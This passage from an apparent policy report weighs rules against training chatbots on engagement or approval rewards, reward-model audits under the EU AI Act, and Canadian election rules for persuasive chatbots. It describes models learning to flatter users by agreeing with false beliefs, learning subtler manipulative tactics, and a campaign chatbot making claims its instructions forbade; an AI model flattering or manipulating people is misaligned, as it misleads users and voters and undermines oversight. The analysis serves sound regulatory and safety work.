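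An authority would have to inspect the training code and records, because it can't tell from a chatbot's answers which reward signal the developer used. Whistleblowers could help if a company's documents didn't match its practice. The cost to companies would depend on the rule. A ban on rewarding longer conversations could reduce the revenue of companies that sell subscriptions or advertising. A ban on users' ratings would make developers hire more experts to judge answers, and they would lose a cheap source of information about mistakes.

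Companies could get around either ban by selecting models instead of rewarding them. A developer could train ten versions without any engagement signal, try each on some of its customers, and release the one that kept them talking longest. Selecting among ten versions is weaker than reinforcement learning, but it favours the same tactics. A useful rule would therefore also have to cover customer tests and release decisions.

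The case against rewarding engagement is stronger than the case against rewarding approval, because longer conversations don't in themselves benefit users, while approval often indicates a good answer. Banning rewards for approval also wouldn't remove flattery that a model has learned from example answers.

### Auditing reward signals

A regulator could require an audit of what a training signal rewards, rather than ban the signal. An auditor would take questions that contain a false belief or a risky plan, have the starting model write many replies, and score them with the company's reward model. If replies that agreed with the user scored higher than honest ones, the company would have to correct the reward before training.

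Small differences in score matter. In an invented example, 20% of the starting model's replies agree with a user's false belief and score 0.6, while the rest correct the user and score 0.5. With β at 10, as in the earlier example, training would raise the share that agree to about 40%. An auditor could predict this before any user had spoken to the new model.

Annex XI of the AI Act already requires providers to document what a general-purpose model is designed to optimise for, and the AI Office can request these documents. But the documents only describe the training goal, and the Act doesn't mention reward models, the programs that score a model during training. A company might therefore argue that evaluating its finished model gives officials no right to test the reward model. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by naming reward signals in the Act.

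The AI Office or an independent auditor bound to secrecy could audit the reward. Scoring several thousand replies costs very little compared with training a large model, though good test cases and qualified staff would cost more than the scoring. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of a finished model, and an audit of the reward might take about as long.

The best objection to auditing reward models is that auditors can test only the replies they think of. During training, the model tries far more replies and may find a kind of flattery that the reward model overrates but the auditors never tested. After Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of their training data, their model still learned subtler tactics. If the reward comes directly from users' clicks, there is no reward model to test in advance, and the auditor would have to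 examine past ratings, which can contain very private conversations. An audit could find an obvious fault early, but the company would still need to test the trained model.

### Election rules for persuasive chatbots

In *Réglementer la persuasion par l'IA*, Hause Lin, a researcher at the Canadian AI institute Mila, proposes rules for campaigns instead of developers. He argues that Canada can regulate most political chatbots through its existing election law. He cites an experiment during the 2025 federal election in which one in 11 voters switched to supporting Mark Carney after a short conversation with a chatbot that promoted him. The figure was one in 13 for a chatbot that promoted Pierre Poilievre. These were stated intentions, so they don't show how people eventually voted.

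At present, online content in Canada counts as regulated advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a placement cost, such as payment for space on a website. A party can run a persuasive chatbot on its own site without meeting that condition. Lin makes five recommendations:

1. Elections Canada, which administers elections, should recognise chatbots that promote or oppose a party or candidate as a regulated political activity.
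2. It should treat payment for distributing such a chatbot as a placement cost.
3. Campaigns should report the costs of developing and running chatbots in a standard form and count them towards spending limits, even if they paid for development before the election.
4. Chatbots should identify themselves and their sponsors during regulated periods, and sponsors should keep records of their instructions.
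5. Partisan chatbots should display the same information all year round.

Lin doesn't propose any limits on training, but his third recommendation would count a party's payments to tune a model for persuasion as campaign spending. Elections Canada would check the returns, and the Commissioner of Canada Elections would investigate possible breaches. Much of this needs only new guidance and forms, so it would cost the state little. Campaigns would have more bookkeeping, and the year-round notices would need a new law.

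Spending limits would restrain persuasion less as AI makes it cheaper. Simon cites estimates that a campaign with $100,000 could persuade about 1,000 voters by traditional methods and about 1,300 to 2,100 with AI. Foreign groups that hide their identity are also unlikely to file accurate spending returns.

The most serious gap concerns chatbots that no campaign controls. If a general assistant had learned in training to describe one party more favourably, there would be no sponsor to name and no campaign costs to report. Lin's rules would still help when a campaign did run the chatbot, because investigators could compare its conversations with the instructions on file. If the campaign had forbidden claims about a rival's health and the chatbot made them anyway, investigators would have reason to examine how the developer had trained the model.
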